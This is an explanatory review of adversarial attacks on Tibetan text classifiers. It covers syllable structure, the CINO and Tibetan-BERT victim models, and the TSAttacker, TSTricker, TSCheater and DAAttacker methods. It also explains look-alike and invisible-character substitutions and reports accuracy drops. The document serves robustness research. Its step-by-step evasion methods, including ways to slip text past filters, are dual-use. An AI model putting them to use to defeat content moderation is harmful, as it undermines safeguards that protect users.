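# Adversarial attacks on language models for low-resource scripts, and the robustness of minority-language NLP

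## Tibetan syllables, the models that read them, and what an adversarial text is

An adversarial text is an input altered slightly so that a language model gives a different answer, while a human reader still understands it the same way. For example, a hate-speech filter might catch a post but miss the same post with one word misspelled. Researchers make such texts mostly to measure a model's robustness, which is how reliably its answers stay the same when the input changes in ways that shouldn't affect them.

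The idea of adversarial attacks came from image recognition, where Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 that noise too faint to notice could make a neural network mislabel a picture. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang applied the idea to English text, misleading reading-comprehension systems by adding distracting sentences to a paragraph. Attacks on Chinese text followed from 2019, starting with ones that replaced words with others that sound alike. *Multi-Granularity Tibetan Textual Adversarial Attack Method Based on Masked Language Model* (Cao, Qun and colleagues, 2024) recounts this history and notes that little of it concerns China's minority languages. Since 2023 a small group of researchers at Tibet University and Minzu University of China has built attacks for Tibetan that depend at every step on the structure of Tibetan writing.

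### How Tibetan writing works

About seven million people speak Tibetan, according to *Towards the Roof of the World* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of computational work on the language. Most live on and around the high plateau in western China, and others live in India, Nepal, Bhutan and Pakistan. Speakers from different regions often cannot understand one another, but they share a written standard.

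Tibetan is a low-resource language, which means developers have little digital text, few labelled examples and little software for training and testing models. The survey places it in a class of languages with some unlabelled text and almost no labelled data. Huang, Tashi and colleagues (2025), in *Tibetan Language and AI*, point out that much of the public text comes from religious or historical sources, which makes it poor training data for a model that has to classify news or chat.

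Tibetan script is an abugida, a script in which each consonant letter carries a built-in vowel ("a" in Tibetan) unless an attached sign changes it. It has 30 consonant letters and 4 vowel signs, for i, u, e and o. These combine into syllables, which are separated by a small dot called the tsheg. No space or other mark shows where a word ends.

A Tibetan syllable is built around a root letter and has up to seven parts. The root may have a prefix before it, a superscript above it and a subscript below it. A vowel sign attaches to this stack, and one or two suffixes may follow. The web standards body W3C illustrates all of these positions with the word འགྲེམས་སྟོན, "exhibition". It is spelled *'grems-ston*, but a speaker from Lhasa pronounces it more like "dremton".

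| Syllable | Part | Letter | In Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| འགྲེམས | prefix | འ | ' |
| | root | ག | g |
| | subscript | ◌ྲ | r |
| | vowel sign | ◌ེ | e |
| | suffix | མ | m |
| | second suffix | ས | s |
| སྟོན | superscript | ས | s |
| | root | ◌ྟ | t |
| | vowel sign | ◌ོ | o |
| | suffix | ན | n |

That makes ten letters. A computer stores eleven items, because the tsheg between the syllables has its own number (a "code point") in Unicode, the international standard for encoding text. A reader sees six columns, because g, r and e are stacked into one column and s, t and o into another. Older Chinese national standards assign a number to each of 7,198 whole stacks, so what counts as one character depends on the encoding. The Tibetan attack studies count Unicode letters.

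The spelling rules are strict. *Tibetan Orthography Notes* (Ishida, 2025) lists only five letters that can serve as prefixes, three as superscripts, four as subscripts and ten as suffixes, and each prefix or superscript goes only with certain roots. Changing the vowel sign in *ston* from o to e gives *sten*, which is a permitted spelling. Changing the t to the breathier th does not give a native Tibetan syllable, because no superscript can sit above th. An attack that edited letters at random would keep producing impossible syllables, and a spelling checker could flag many of them. But it could not safely flag everything irregular, because Sanskrit words in Tibetan letters use stacks that the native rules forbid.

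So a program can split Tibetan text into letters, syllables or words. Cao, Qun and colleagues list only letters and words for English, and only characters and words for Chinese. English has spoken syllables, but its writing does not mark them. By changing a Tibetan syllable, an attacker can alter as little as one vowel sign or as much as a whole word, since many Tibetan words are one syllable long.

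Software can also find syllables more easily than words. It can locate syllables by looking for the dots, although several grammatical particles fuse with the syllable before them and look like ordinary final letters. Finding words is much harder because it takes a segmenter, a program that guesses where the boundaries fall, and the guesses can be bad. *Syllable- and Word-Level Evaluation of Tibetan OCR* (Moore and Lauren, 2026) cites scores for agreement between three segmenters and human annotators on transcripts of speech, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A dictionary-based program scored 0.027, a neural model for Tibetan 0.372, and a prompted commercial language model 0.656.

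Misspellings make it harder to divide Tibetan text into words. *Evaluating Tibetan Speech Recognition Across Dialects and Adaptation Regimes* (2026) explains that Botok, a dictionary-based segmenter, leaves a syllable it cannot match as a separate unit, so one wrong syllable can split a word into several. That study dealt with speech recognition errors, but an attacker who alters a syllable creates the same situation deliberately. Results for "word-level" attacks on Tibetan therefore depend partly on the segmenter.

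### From text to classifier

A language model works on numbers, so a tokenizer first cuts the text into pieces from a fixed list, the vocabulary, and the model then looks up a vector (a row of numbers) for each piece. Different models cut text in different places. Tibetan-BERT, one of the models attacked in the studies, splits text into syllables and parts of syllables. TiBERT, a different Tibetan model, splits it into words, parts of words and syllables. The Tibetan word for "exhibition" could therefore be two pieces in Tibetan-BERT and one in TiBERT.

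Multilingual tokenizers tend to split Tibetan into much smaller pieces. Moore and Lauren report that Qwen3-VL, a recent Chinese image-and-text model, uses about 1.33 pieces per Tibetan character. Syllables in Tibetan news titles average around four letters, so the model would need about five pieces per syllable.

This is one reason a tiny change can have a large effect. If a misspelled syllable is missing from the vocabulary, the tokenizer breaks it into smaller fragments or replaces it with an "unknown" token. A change that the reader sees as one misplaced stroke then gives the model a different sequence of vectors, perhaps one that was rare in training.

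Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a large body of unlabelled text. BERT, an English model from Google that most of the models here resemble, learns to predict hidden pieces of a text from the rest, and the training program adjusts the model's internal weights to improve later predictions. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller set of labelled examples for one task, such as news titles with their topics. The result is a classifier, which assigns a probability to every possible label for a text and outputs the most probable one.

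Pretraining a model and then fine-tuning it suits a language with few labelled examples, because most of the learning happens during pretraining, which doesn't require labels. Any weaknesses from pretraining also carry over to the fine-tuned model.

### The victim models and their test data

The studies call a model under attack a victim model, and they build their victim models from Tibetan-BERT and CINO. Tibetan-BERT, which came out in 2022, was the first BERT-style model for Tibetan and covers only that language. CINO covers Standard Chinese, Cantonese and six minority languages of China: Tibetan, Mongolian, Uyghur, Kazakh, Zhuang and Korean.

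CINO is an adaptation of XLM-R, a model for about 100 languages. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2022) report in *CINO* that XLM-R's training text contained 46.9 gigabytes of simplified Chinese, 0.4 gigabytes of Uyghur and no Tibetan, and that its tokenizer could not handle the Tibetan script. They therefore trained a new tokenizer of 16,000 pieces on Tibetan text, did the same for Mongolian, and merged both into XLM-R's vocabulary. They then removed every piece that never occurred in their own training text, which left 135,359 pieces.

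The vectors for the new pieces started out random, while the rest of the network kept XLM-R's weights. The model had to learn Tibetan in a second round of pretraining, which used 28 gigabytes of text across all the languages and hid a fifth of the pieces from the model. CINO's developers chose one model for several languages over a separate model for each partly because earlier work had found that low-resource languages benefit from being trained together with others. The attack studies use up to three sizes of CINO: small, base (12 layers) and large (24 layers).

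The tasks use two datasets. The Tibetan News Classification Corpus (TNCC) comes from the website China Tibet Online and sorts text into twelve classes: politics, economics, education, tourism, environment, language, literature, religion, arts, medicine, customs and instruments. One part contains titles and the other contains whole documents. TU_SA contains 10,000 sentences for sentiment analysis, half positive and half negative. The sentences come from two public Chinese datasets and were translated into Tibetan and proofread.

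| Dataset | Labels | Texts | Texts for testing | Average length in syllables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TNCC titles | 12 topics | 9,276 | 927 | 16 |
| TNCC documents | 12 topics | 9,204 | 920 | 689 |
| TU_SA | positive, negative | 10,000 | 1,000 | 28 |

These tests are small and narrow. TNCC contains news from one website, and TU_SA contains text translated from Chinese, so results on TU_SA may not carry over to posts that Tibetans write themselves.

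The victim models also make many errors without any attack. *Pay Attention to the Robustness of Chinese Minority Language Models!* (Cao, Dawa and colleagues, 2023), the first of the Tibetan attack studies, reports that the base and large versions of CINO labelled 67% and 69% of the test titles correctly, and 74% and 78% of the test sentences in TU_SA. The study also found that accuracy varied with the mark between syllables. TNCC comes with a space where the tsheg should be. The large CINO, when fine-tuned on titles with the tsheg restored, got 70.4% right on a validation set, against 67.9% with spaces and 68.6% with nothing between the syllables. A gap of two or three points on 927 titles is only about twenty titles, but the tsheg gave the best result in all four comparisons, across both model sizes and both parts of the corpus.

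### What counts as an attack

Write $F$ for the classifier, $x$ for the original text and $P(y|x)$ for the probability that the classifier gives to label $y$. Its answer is the most probable label:

$$F(x) = \arg\max_{y} P(y|x)$$

The attacker looks for an altered text $x' = x + \delta$, where $\delta$ stands for the change, such that

$$F(x') \neq F(x)$$

while $\delta$ stays small. In one example from Cao, Qun and colleagues, a classifier gave 99.6% to "tourism" for a title about travelling in Tibet. With one word altered, the answer became "politics", at 55%.

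Both conditions are somewhat loose. The 2023 study writes the second formula with the true label in place of $F(x)$. The two versions differ only when the classifier got the original text wrong, as these classifiers do for about three titles in ten. In that case, under the version above, an attack that changes the wrong answer to the right one counts as a success. The working programs stop as soon as the answer changes, even if the new answer is correct.

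"Small" is defined even more loosely. The formal definitions bound the change by some quantity $\varepsilon$, but nobody gives $\varepsilon$ a value. In practice, the attacks restrict which syllables or words (the candidates) can replace an original one, but not how many they replace in a text. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (Cao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) treats a change as imperceptible if the new text stays close to the old one in looks or in meaning. A change can therefore qualify on looks alone even if it produces a different syllable, as when *ston* becomes *sten*.

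Attacks also differ in what the attacker can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate from them which change to the input would shift the output most. HotFlip, a 2018 attack on English, works this way. In a score-based attack, the attacker submits texts, sees the probabilities the model returns, and finds by trial and error which replacement most lowers the probability of the correct label. In a label-only attack, the attacker sees only the model's final answer. Many papers call both score-based and label-only attacks "black-box", and some call them "soft-label" and "hard-label" respectively.

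The Tibetan attacks are score-based. A website that deletes a post does not usually publish the probability behind the decision, so an outsider would see only the label and could not run these attacks on it directly. Cao, Qun and colleagues leave label-only methods to future work, and argue that score-based ones are still useful to developers who want to strengthen a model before release. Anyone can download their victim models, however, and attack them with full white-box access.

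### How researchers measure an attack

Accuracy drop is the classifier's accuracy before the attack minus its accuracy after. In the Tibetan studies, attack success rate is the share of all test texts whose predicted label changed, whether or not the original prediction was correct.

Success rate and accuracy drop can look very different for the same attack. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 750 of 1,000 sentences as positive or negative, and an attack flips every answer. The success rate is 100%. But with only two labels, flipping a wrong answer makes it right, so the 250 mistakes become correct answers and accuracy falls from 75% to 25%, a drop of 50 points. With twelve labels, a wrong answer can change to another wrong answer, and the drop can be nearly as large as the original accuracy. Accuracy drops on TU_SA and TNCC are therefore not directly comparable.

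Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. The studies do not all count these edits in the same unit. For the first Tibetan attack, run on news titles against the base version of CINO, the 2023 study reports an average distance of 1.64 syllables, while Cao, Qun and colleagues report 5.06 letters for the same attack on the same model.

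Visual similarity measures how closely images of the two texts match, and equals 1 when the images are identical. Cosine similarity is based on the angle between the vectors that a model assigns to the two texts, and equals 1 when the vectors point the same way. Researchers take a high cosine similarity as a sign that the meaning is preserved. *TSCheater* (Cao, Gesang and colleagues, 2024) calculates it with vectors from Tibetan-BERT, which is also one of the models under attack.

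## How a syllable-level attack finds its replacements

A syllable-level attack has to choose which syllables to replace and what to replace them with. Three attacks on Tibetan, TSAttacker, TSTricker and TSCheater, use the same search to choose the syllables but get their candidate replacements from different sources.

### Scoring the syllables

The search starts from a text $x$ and the label $y$ that the classifier gives it. It tries to lower $P(y|x)$ until another label becomes more probable.

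The program first measures how much each syllable matters. It hides the $i$-th syllable behind an "unknown" token, submits the result $\hat{x}_i$, and records how far the probability falls:

$$S_i = P(y|x) - P(y|\hat{x}_i)$$

This is the syllable's saliency. Next the program puts each candidate for that syllable into the text, one at a time, and leaves the other syllables alone. It keeps the candidate that causes the largest fall. Write $\Delta P_i^*$ for that fall. The syllable's score is then

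$$H_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}} \cdot \Delta P_i^*$$

The fraction is the softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. The program sorts the syllables by $H$, makes the substitutions in that order, and checks the label after each one. It stops when the label changes, and the attack fails if it runs out of syllables first.

Ren, Deng and colleagues devised this scoring rule for English in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (2019), using synonyms from a dictionary as candidate replacements. The Tibetan attacks use the same rule but take their candidates from a different source.

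Here is an example with three syllables and invented numbers:

| Syllable | Saliency $S$ | Largest fall $\Delta P^*$ | Softmax weight | Score $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.409 | 0.082 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.303 | 0.136 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.288 | 0.014 |

The attack replaces syllable B first, although A is four times as salient. Suppose the task has two labels and the classifier initially gives its answer a probability of 75%. Replacing B lowers that to 30%, which flips the answer, so the attack ends after one replacement. Replacing A would have lowered it only to 55%, and the attack would have had to continue.

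B ranks first because the softmax weights vary little from one syllable to another. Every saliency in a text is the same $P(y|x)$ minus another probability, so two saliencies can differ by at most 1, and the heaviest weight can be at most $e \approx 2.72$ times the lightest. In the table, the saliencies of A and B differ by 0.30, which makes A's weight $e^{0.30} \approx 1.35$ times B's. B's largest fall in probability is 2.25 times A's, so B still scores higher. If the rule multiplied $\Delta P^*$ by $S$ itself, the scores would be 0.080, 0.045 and 0.003, and A would go first.

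So the order depends mostly on how effective the candidates are, and saliency only adjusts it. This seems sensible, because a syllable can be important and still be hard to attack. For example, if "tourism" is the classifier's best clue in a title, hiding the word removes that clue. But if all the candidates are near-synonyms like "travel" and "trip", any of them would restore it.

*Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022) also offers some evidence from adversarial texts made by people. It reports a correlation of 0.26 between the average saliency of the replaced words and the success of the attack. Saliency is therefore worth using, but it accounts for only about 7% of the variation in success.

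### What the search can miss

The program chooses every replacement based on the original text. By the time it makes the fifth substitution, four other syllables have changed, but it never checks whether the fifth replacement is still a good choice.

This matters most when a text contains the same clue twice. Suppose two words in a title each point to tourism. Replacing either one has little effect because the other is still there, so both get low scores. Replacing both might flip the label, but the program does that only if it happens to reach both in its list.

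The search can also keep the wrong candidate when there are many labels, because it compares candidates only by how far they lower the probability of the correct label. Suppose a classifier with twelve topics gives the correct one 60%. One candidate lowers that to 35% and spreads the rest over the other eleven topics, none of which gets more than 20%, so the label stays the same. Another lowers it only to 42% but gives 50% to "politics", which flips the label. The program keeps the first candidate. This can't happen with two labels, because any probability one label loses goes to the other.

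Cao and colleagues' pseudocode for TSAttacker also scores every syllable before it substitutes any. The program doesn't stop if a trial replacement flips the label during scoring, so it may make two or three substitutions where one would have been enough. It keeps substituting until the label flips, through the whole list if necessary, including syllables whose best candidate raises the probability of the original label.

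The edit distances reported for these attacks are therefore not the smallest that would fool a classifier. A text that survives the attack isn't necessarily safe either, because a better search over the same candidates might have found a change that fooled the classifier.

### Counting the queries

A query is one text submitted to the classifier. For a text of $n$ syllables with $k$ candidates each, the search needs one query for the original text, $n$ to hide each syllable, $nk$ to try the candidates, and up to $n$ more to check the label during the substitutions:

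$$1 + n + nk + n = 1 + n(k+2)$$

With 50 candidates for each syllable, attacking an average news title of 16 syllables takes up to 833 queries, 800 of them to try candidates. A sentence of 28 syllables takes up to 1,457 queries, and a news document of 689 syllables would take nearly 36,000.

The figure of 50 comes from TSTricker. TSAttacker limits how much candidates may differ from the original but not how many there are, so the number varies from syllable to syllable. All of these queries go to the victim model. Generating the candidate lists requires no such queries, because the attacker can do that with other tools.

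Choosing every replacement against the original text saves many queries. A search that retried every remaining candidate after each substitution could need 6,800 queries for the same title. *Searching for a Search Method* (2020), which compares search algorithms for attacks on text, measured how much the extra queries help. On two sets of reviews, methods that rank the words once and then work down the list did well with few queries. Slower methods, which reconsider the whole text at every step, overtook them when many queries were allowed. On a third dataset, SNLI, ranking the words was not worth the queries it took, and other algorithms used their queries more effectively.

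The Tibetan search falls between these. It ranks the syllables only once, but the ranking takes far more computation than in a method that just hides each word, because the search tries every candidate replacement before making its first substitution.

The choice of candidates can matter as much as the search. In one comparison in *Searching for a Search Method*, the same greedy algorithm succeeded 39.5% of the time with candidates from word vectors, 63.2% with candidates from WordNet (a database of English synonyms) and 93.2% with candidates from HowNet (a database that breaks word meanings into basic units). The number of queries also rose, from 810 to 1,480 to 3,668. A bigger pool makes an attack stronger, whether or not the extra candidates mean the same as the original word.

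### Candidates with similar vectors

TSAttacker finds candidate replacements with fastText, a program that learns a vector for each word from the words that appear near it. In 2018 Edouard Grave and colleagues released fastText vectors for 157 languages, trained on Wikipedia and on Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. The Tibetan set has vectors for syllables, but also for entries such as "MP3", "PNG" and "File". Cao and colleagues removed those entries, which left 7,652 syllables, including nearly all the common ones.

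The candidates for a syllable are all the others whose vectors point in nearly the same direction. The measure is cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between two vectors:

$$d = 1 - \cos\theta \le d_{max}$$

TSAttacker sets $d_{max}$ to 0.2929, which corresponds to an angle of 45°. A syllable that is not in the list, or that has no neighbour within 45°, has no candidates and stays unchanged.

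Cao and colleagues also tried limits of 30° and 60°. Wider angles made the attack more damaging, as expected from a larger pool of replacements, but barely changed the average edit distance. The study counts edits in syllables, so replacing one syllable counts as one edit whether the new one is a close synonym or unrelated. Edit distance therefore doesn't measure how a wider angle affects meaning, and Cao and colleagues warn that the new syllables may not be very similar to the old ones.

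Replacing a syllable with one that has a similar vector tends to preserve the general subject of a text. Syllables that appear in the same kinds of sentence get similar vectors, so a replacement for a syllable in a place name is likely to come from another place name. But opposites also appear in the same kinds of sentence, so "good" and "bad" have similar vectors in most languages, as do different numbers and different months. This may not matter much for sorting news by topic, but it matters a lot for judging whether a review is positive.

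Working with syllables creates another problem, because many Tibetan words have two or more, and a syllable inside a longer word may contribute little of its own meaning. An English attack of this kind might replace "butter" in "butterfly" with "margarine" because the vectors for "butter" and "margarine" are close, even though "margarinefly" is not a word. FastText also gives each syllable one fixed vector, so a syllable's candidate replacements are the same in every sentence.

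### Candidates that fit the gap

TSTricker chooses candidate replacements based on the sentence. It uses a masked language model, which is trained like BERT to predict hidden pieces of a text. The attack hides a syllable and takes the model's 50 most probable predictions other than the original syllable.

Cao and colleagues built two versions of the attack. The syllable version gets its candidate replacements from Tibetan-BERT. The word version gets them from TiBERT and uses the segmenter TibetSegEYE to find the words in the original text. Both then run the search described above, one over syllables and the other over words.

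A masked language model predicts what fits the context, so its replacements tend to preserve grammar and fluency, but they can easily change the meaning. If the last word of "The food was excellent" is masked, "terrible" fits just as well. Tibetan negates a verb with a single short syllable, *mi* or *ma*, so one replacement can reverse the meaning of a statement without introducing a visible error.

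That makes the results hard to interpret. If the attack changes "excellent" to "terrible" and the classifier's output changes from positive to negative, the program records a success, even though the new label is correct and a human reader would have changed their answer too.

In one published example, a cheerful sentence translated from Chinese social media, both versions of TSTricker altered the word for "cute", and the classifier's prediction went from over 99% positive to over 99% negative. That word expresses much of the sentence's positive feeling. Native speakers thought the syllable version kept the meaning of the published examples but the word version changed it.

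The word version also makes larger changes, because words are longer than syllables, and the segmenter's mistakes affect its replacements. If TibetSegEYE puts a boundary in the wrong place, TiBERT will have to fill a gap that starts in the middle of one word and ends in the middle of another.

When the victim is a fine-tuned Tibetan-BERT, all of the syllable-level attack's candidates come from the victim's own vocabulary. The replacements must therefore work by changing how the classifier interprets ordinary syllables, because they can't break a syllable into fragments or turn it into an "unknown" token.

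### Candidates that look alike

TSCheater picks replacement candidates by how similar they look to the original, without considering context. The idea is that readers often don't notice a wrong syllable if it looks almost right.

Tibetan has many syllables that look alike. The letters ང (ng) and ད (d) have similar shapes and both can end a syllable, so དང (*dang*, "and") looks much like དད (*dad*, the first syllable of a word for "faith"). Several letters can also share one dense stack, so two syllables can differ in just one small detail.

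To find such pairs systematically, Cao and colleagues built a database called TSVSDB, short for Tibetan syllable visual similarity database. They rendered 18,833 syllables as images and compared the images by normalized cross-correlation. In its simplest form, for two images with pixel values $A_p$ and $B_p$, this is

$$\mathrm{NCC} = \frac{\sum_p A_p B_p}{\sqrt{\sum_p A_p^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_p B_p^2}}$$

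Some versions subtract the average brightness first, but identical images score 1 either way. The formula is the same as for the cosine between two vectors, so TSVSDB compares images roughly as TSAttacker compares fastText vectors. The database keeps every pair that scores above 0.8. Comparing all the syllables with one another involves about 177 million pairs, but this has to be done only once. After that, the attack can look up the candidates for any syllable.

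TSCheater can replace words as well as syllables. To build candidates for a word, it forms every combination of the look-alikes of the word's syllables (their Cartesian product). If one syllable has 10 look-alikes and the next has 12, there are 120 combinations. The number grows quickly with word length, and each combination the program tries requires another query.

Look-alike replacements tend to preserve a text's appearance, and readers can often recover the intended meaning as they would with a typo. Read literally, though, the new text may mean something else or nothing at all. Cao and colleagues argue that syllables which look alike also tend to be related in meaning. They are partly right, because a Tibetan verb has up to four stems, which are often spelled almost the same. The stems of the verb "to accomplish", for example, are *sgrub*, *bsgrubs*, *bsgrub* and *sgrubs*. Swapping one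 for another changes the tense or mood but keeps the verb's basic meaning. But *dang* and *dad* are unrelated in meaning, and the database does not distinguish such pairs from related ones.

The pixel score is also only a rough guide to what readers notice. A vowel sign covers few pixels, so two syllables that differ only in the vowel can score high, even though a reader may need that sign to tell them apart. Shifting a syllable's image slightly to one side lowers the score, but readers don't notice the shift. The score also depends on the font, because two syllables that look nearly identical in one typeface can be easy to distinguish in another, and the attacker doesn't choose the typeface on the reader's screen.

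TSVSDB is more likely than the other two sources to introduce rare syllables. It has about two and a half times as many as TSAttacker's list, and nothing in the method favours common ones. Rare syllables are more likely to be missing from the victim model's vocabulary, and a visual attack can exploit this weakness much more easily than an attack that draws on a language model's likely predictions.

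### Would it work for Devanagari and Bengali?

Cao and colleagues say the visual method should carry over to other abugidas, including Devanagari, the script used for Hindi and Nepali, but they have not tested this. The argument is reasonable, and it applies equally to the Bengali script. Both scripts are abugidas that combine consonants into compound shapes, so many syllables differ only in a detail.

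The method is also attractive for languages with few digital resources, because a researcher needs only a list of syllables and a font to build something like TSVSDB. TSAttacker requires good vectors, and TSTricker requires a pretrained model for the language.

In *Robust Neural Machine Translation for Abugidas by Glyph Perturbation*, Kaing, Ding and colleagues (2024) tried image-based changes on Bengali, Hindi, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Thai. They turned each consonant and its attached signs into an image, compared the images, and replaced some of these consonant groups in the input of a translation system. Translation from all six languages into English got much worse, and the quality score came close to zero in the worst cases.

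This is encouraging for the general idea, but the experiment differed from TSCheater in several ways. Kaing and colleagues made their replacements at random, with a set probability for each position, instead of searching for the most damaging ones. They attacked translation systems rather than classifiers. In the main attack, they set the similarity threshold at 1, so they used only replacements whose images were identical to the original's. TSCheater accepts anything above 0.8, so it makes changes that a careful reader can see.

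Their experience also suggests that a transfer would take some work. Both Devanagari and Bengali have a horizontal line along the top of most letters. Images of letters that otherwise look quite different will share those pixels, which raises their correlation. The threshold of 0.8 that works for Tibetan would therefore probably let in too many candidates. Kaing and colleagues had a similar problem when two images shared a consonant and differed only in the attached signs. They blanked out the consonant's pixels before comparing the images. That worked except where a consonant in Bengali or Hindi changed shape when combined with other signs, and they skipped those cases.

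Hindi and Bengali also have no tsheg. They put spaces between words but don't mark syllable boundaries, so a program would have to find the syllables by rule. This is easier than finding Tibetan words, since the rules depend only on which characters are consonants and which are signs. None of these obstacles looks serious to method designers who know the scripts, but nobody knows how well the search works on Hindi or Bengali classifiers because it hasn't been run against them.

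### Same appearance, different codes

A computer can often store what looks like the same writing in more than one way. If two stored versions produce identical images, a reader cannot see that one has replaced the other.

Cao and colleagues list several causes. For historical reasons, China's national standards have two sets of codes for Tibetan, a basic set and an extension set. Letters from different scripts can look the same, as the Latin x and the Cyrillic х do. Some characters are invisible, such as the zero-width non-joiner, which takes up no space and prevents two letters from connecting. Persian spelling needs it for certain prefixes, suffixes and compounds, but in most other languages it has no visible effect.

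Even within Unicode, software can store the letters of one Tibetan stack in different orders, as Cao and colleagues note in their survey. Kaing and colleagues found similar variation in the other abugidas. A text might repeat a sign, reorder two signs, or store a vowel as two characters instead of the usual one, and still look the same on screen.

A tokenizer may split two identical-looking words into different pieces if they are encoded differently, just as it does with a misspelling. Encoding tricks are the clearest example of adversarial text because the reader sees no change, so the meaning is unquestionably the same.

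A homoglyph attack swaps characters that look the same, but not every attack given that name does this. *TRIDENT and SHAKTI* (2026), a benchmark for detecting AI-written Hindi text, includes a "homoglyph" attack whose example replaces the Devanagari letter र with the Latin letter r. The letters stand for similar sounds but don't look very similar, and a Hindi reader would probably notice a Latin letter in the middle of a word.

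Developers can undo many of these changes by normalizing text, which means converting every variant to one standard form before the model sees it. The survey of Tibetan research calls for shared conventions for doing this. Unicode's standard procedure merges some equivalent sequences, but it keeps Latin x and Cyrillic х distinct because they are different letters. Removing invisible characters is safe in some languages but damages text in others. A filter that deletes every zero-width non-joiner will misspell Persian, so a system that serves many languages can't apply the rule that suits English to all of them.

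### Choosing syllables from inside the model

*Tibetan Adversarial Sample Generation for Classification Tasks* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes DAAttacker (Dynamic Adaptive Attacker). Because it is a white-box attack, it doesn't have to hide syllables one after another to find the important ones.

It starts with the gradient, which tells how strongly the model's error would respond to a small change in a syllable's vector. The program multiplies the size of the gradient by a second number, the Mahalanobis distance of the syllable's fastText vector $v$ from the average vector $\mu$:

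$$m = \sqrt{(v - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (v - \mu)}$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the components of the vectors vary together, so $m$ measures how unusual a syllable's vector is after accounting for ordinary variation. This measure does not depend on the victim model. When syllables have equal gradients, it favours the more unusual ones. DAAttacker then works on the four syllables with the highest products.

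For each of the four, it generates six kinds of edit. One replaces a syllable with another that has a similar vector, one swaps two syllables, and one replaces a character with its neighbour on a Tibetan keyboard. The other three swap, insert or delete units inside a syllable. The Chinese term for these units usually means a whole stack of letters, but Li and colleagues list the units as 30 consonants and 4 vowel signs, so by their definition the edits apply to single letters.

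Li and colleagues value the keyboard and insertion edits partly because they resemble real typing errors. They describe all six edits as adapted to the rules of Tibetan writing, but the steps they give include no spelling check, and inserting or deleting a letter can easily produce a syllable that the rules forbid. A reader may easily correct such an edit, but a spelling checker can also easily flag it. Swapping two syllables keeps each one correctly spelled and can scramble a word or phrase.

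To choose among the edits, the program adds up two quantities with adjustable weights:

$$\text{score} = \alpha \cdot \text{Jaccard} + \beta \cdot \Delta P$$

Here $\Delta P$ is the change in the classifier's probability, as before. The Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct syllables that the original and altered texts share, divided by the number that occur in either. It is meant to reward edits that leave the text mostly intact, but it is a crude measure. In a title of 16 different syllables, replacing one with any new syllable leaves 15 shared out of 17, or 0.88, whether the new syllable is a near-synonym, a typing error or nonsense. Swapping two syllables leaves the set unchanged and scores a perfect 1, even though the words are now in the wrong order. The formula therefore gives swaps a small bonus unrelated to their readability.

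DAAttacker can also reject texts that have drifted too far from the original. It averages the fastText vectors of all the syllables in each text and turns the angle $\theta$ between the two averages into a similarity:

$$\text{sim} = 1 - \frac{\theta}{\pi}$$

Li and colleagues consider a similarity of 0.85 enough to keep the core meaning, and expect readers to notice almost nothing above 0.9. The 0.85 threshold corresponds to an angle of 27°, but it is less strict than that suggests because the syllable vectors are averaged. Suppose the 16 syllables of a title had vectors of equal length, all at right angles to one another, and the attack replaced one syllable with a completely unrelated one. The similarity would still be about 0.89. Real vectors usually have more in common, which would raise the figure. Swapping two syllables gives a similarity of exactly 1, because an average doesn't depend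 on order. Replacing one *mi* or *ma* could reverse the meaning of a sentence while barely changing the average.

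## Attack experiments on Tibetan classifiers

In each of the published experiments, researchers split the datasets 8:1:1 into training, validation and test texts. They fine-tune a pretrained model on the training texts, keep the version that scores best on the validation texts, and attack it on the unseen test texts. In 2023, Cao and colleagues attacked six classifiers, made by fine-tuning the base and large versions of CINO separately on news titles, news documents and the TU_SA sentiment sentences. The 2024 TSTricker study dropped the news documents and added Tibetan-BERT and the small version of CINO, for a total of eight classifiers.

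### How much damage the attacks did

TSAttacker cut the base CINO model's accuracy on titles from 67.3% to 30.9% by replacing an average of 1.64 syllables in titles of about 16 syllables. It cut the same model's accuracy on sentiment from 74.3% to 51.9%. TSTricker was much more effective. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the accuracy drop in percentage points, and the second is the attack success rate, the percentage of all test texts whose label changed.

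| Data | Attack | Tibetan-BERT | CINO small | CINO base | CINO large | Average edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titles | TSAttacker | 34.2 / 80.9 | 35.9 / 74.0 | 36.5 / 76.1 | 34.3 / 74.9 | 5.1–5.6 letters |
| | TSTricker, syllables | 51.2 / 99.7 | 56.9 / 99.9 | 54.1 / 99.9 | 54.3 / 99.8 | 4.1–5.9 letters |
| | TSTricker, words | 51.2 / 99.6 | 55.9 / 98.1 | 55.7 / 99.4 | 52.9 / 98.2 | 10.2–13.0 letters |
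| Documents | TSAttacker | – | – | 38.6 / 71.2 | 32.8 / 67.0 | 39–42 syllables |
| Sentiment | TSAttacker | 15.7 / 68.1 | 22.6 / 66.4 | 22.4 / 63.8 | 26.6 / 65.7 | 7.3–8.1 letters |
| | TSTricker, syllables | 30.8 / 97.4 | 43.0 / 97.8 | 47.3 / 98.7 | 50.6 / 95.2 | 5.5–9.2 letters |
| | TSTricker, words | 28.7 / 93.9 | 40.5 / 94.7 | 42.0 / 90.6 | 51.0 / 95.6 | 14.2–17.0 letters |

The syllable version of TSTricker changed between 95.2% and 99.9% of the labels. Against the base CINO, only one title out of 927 kept its label. The word version changed about as many labels but usually edited two to three times as many letters. An average title has about 64 letters, so editing 13 letters changes about a fifth of it.

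The syllable version of TSTricker also needed fewer edits against Tibetan-BERT than against any CINO model, on both titles and sentiment. TSAttacker shows no such difference. A likely reason is that the syllable version of TSTricker takes its candidates from Tibetan-BERT, so the attacker and the victim started from the same pretrained model.

Cao and colleagues report that TSCheater, which uses look-alike syllables, reduced accuracy about as much as TSTricker with about half as many letter edits or fewer. Part of this difference comes from the method itself, because syllables that look alike tend to share most of their letters. The study gives accuracy drops and edit distances for TSCheater but no success rates.

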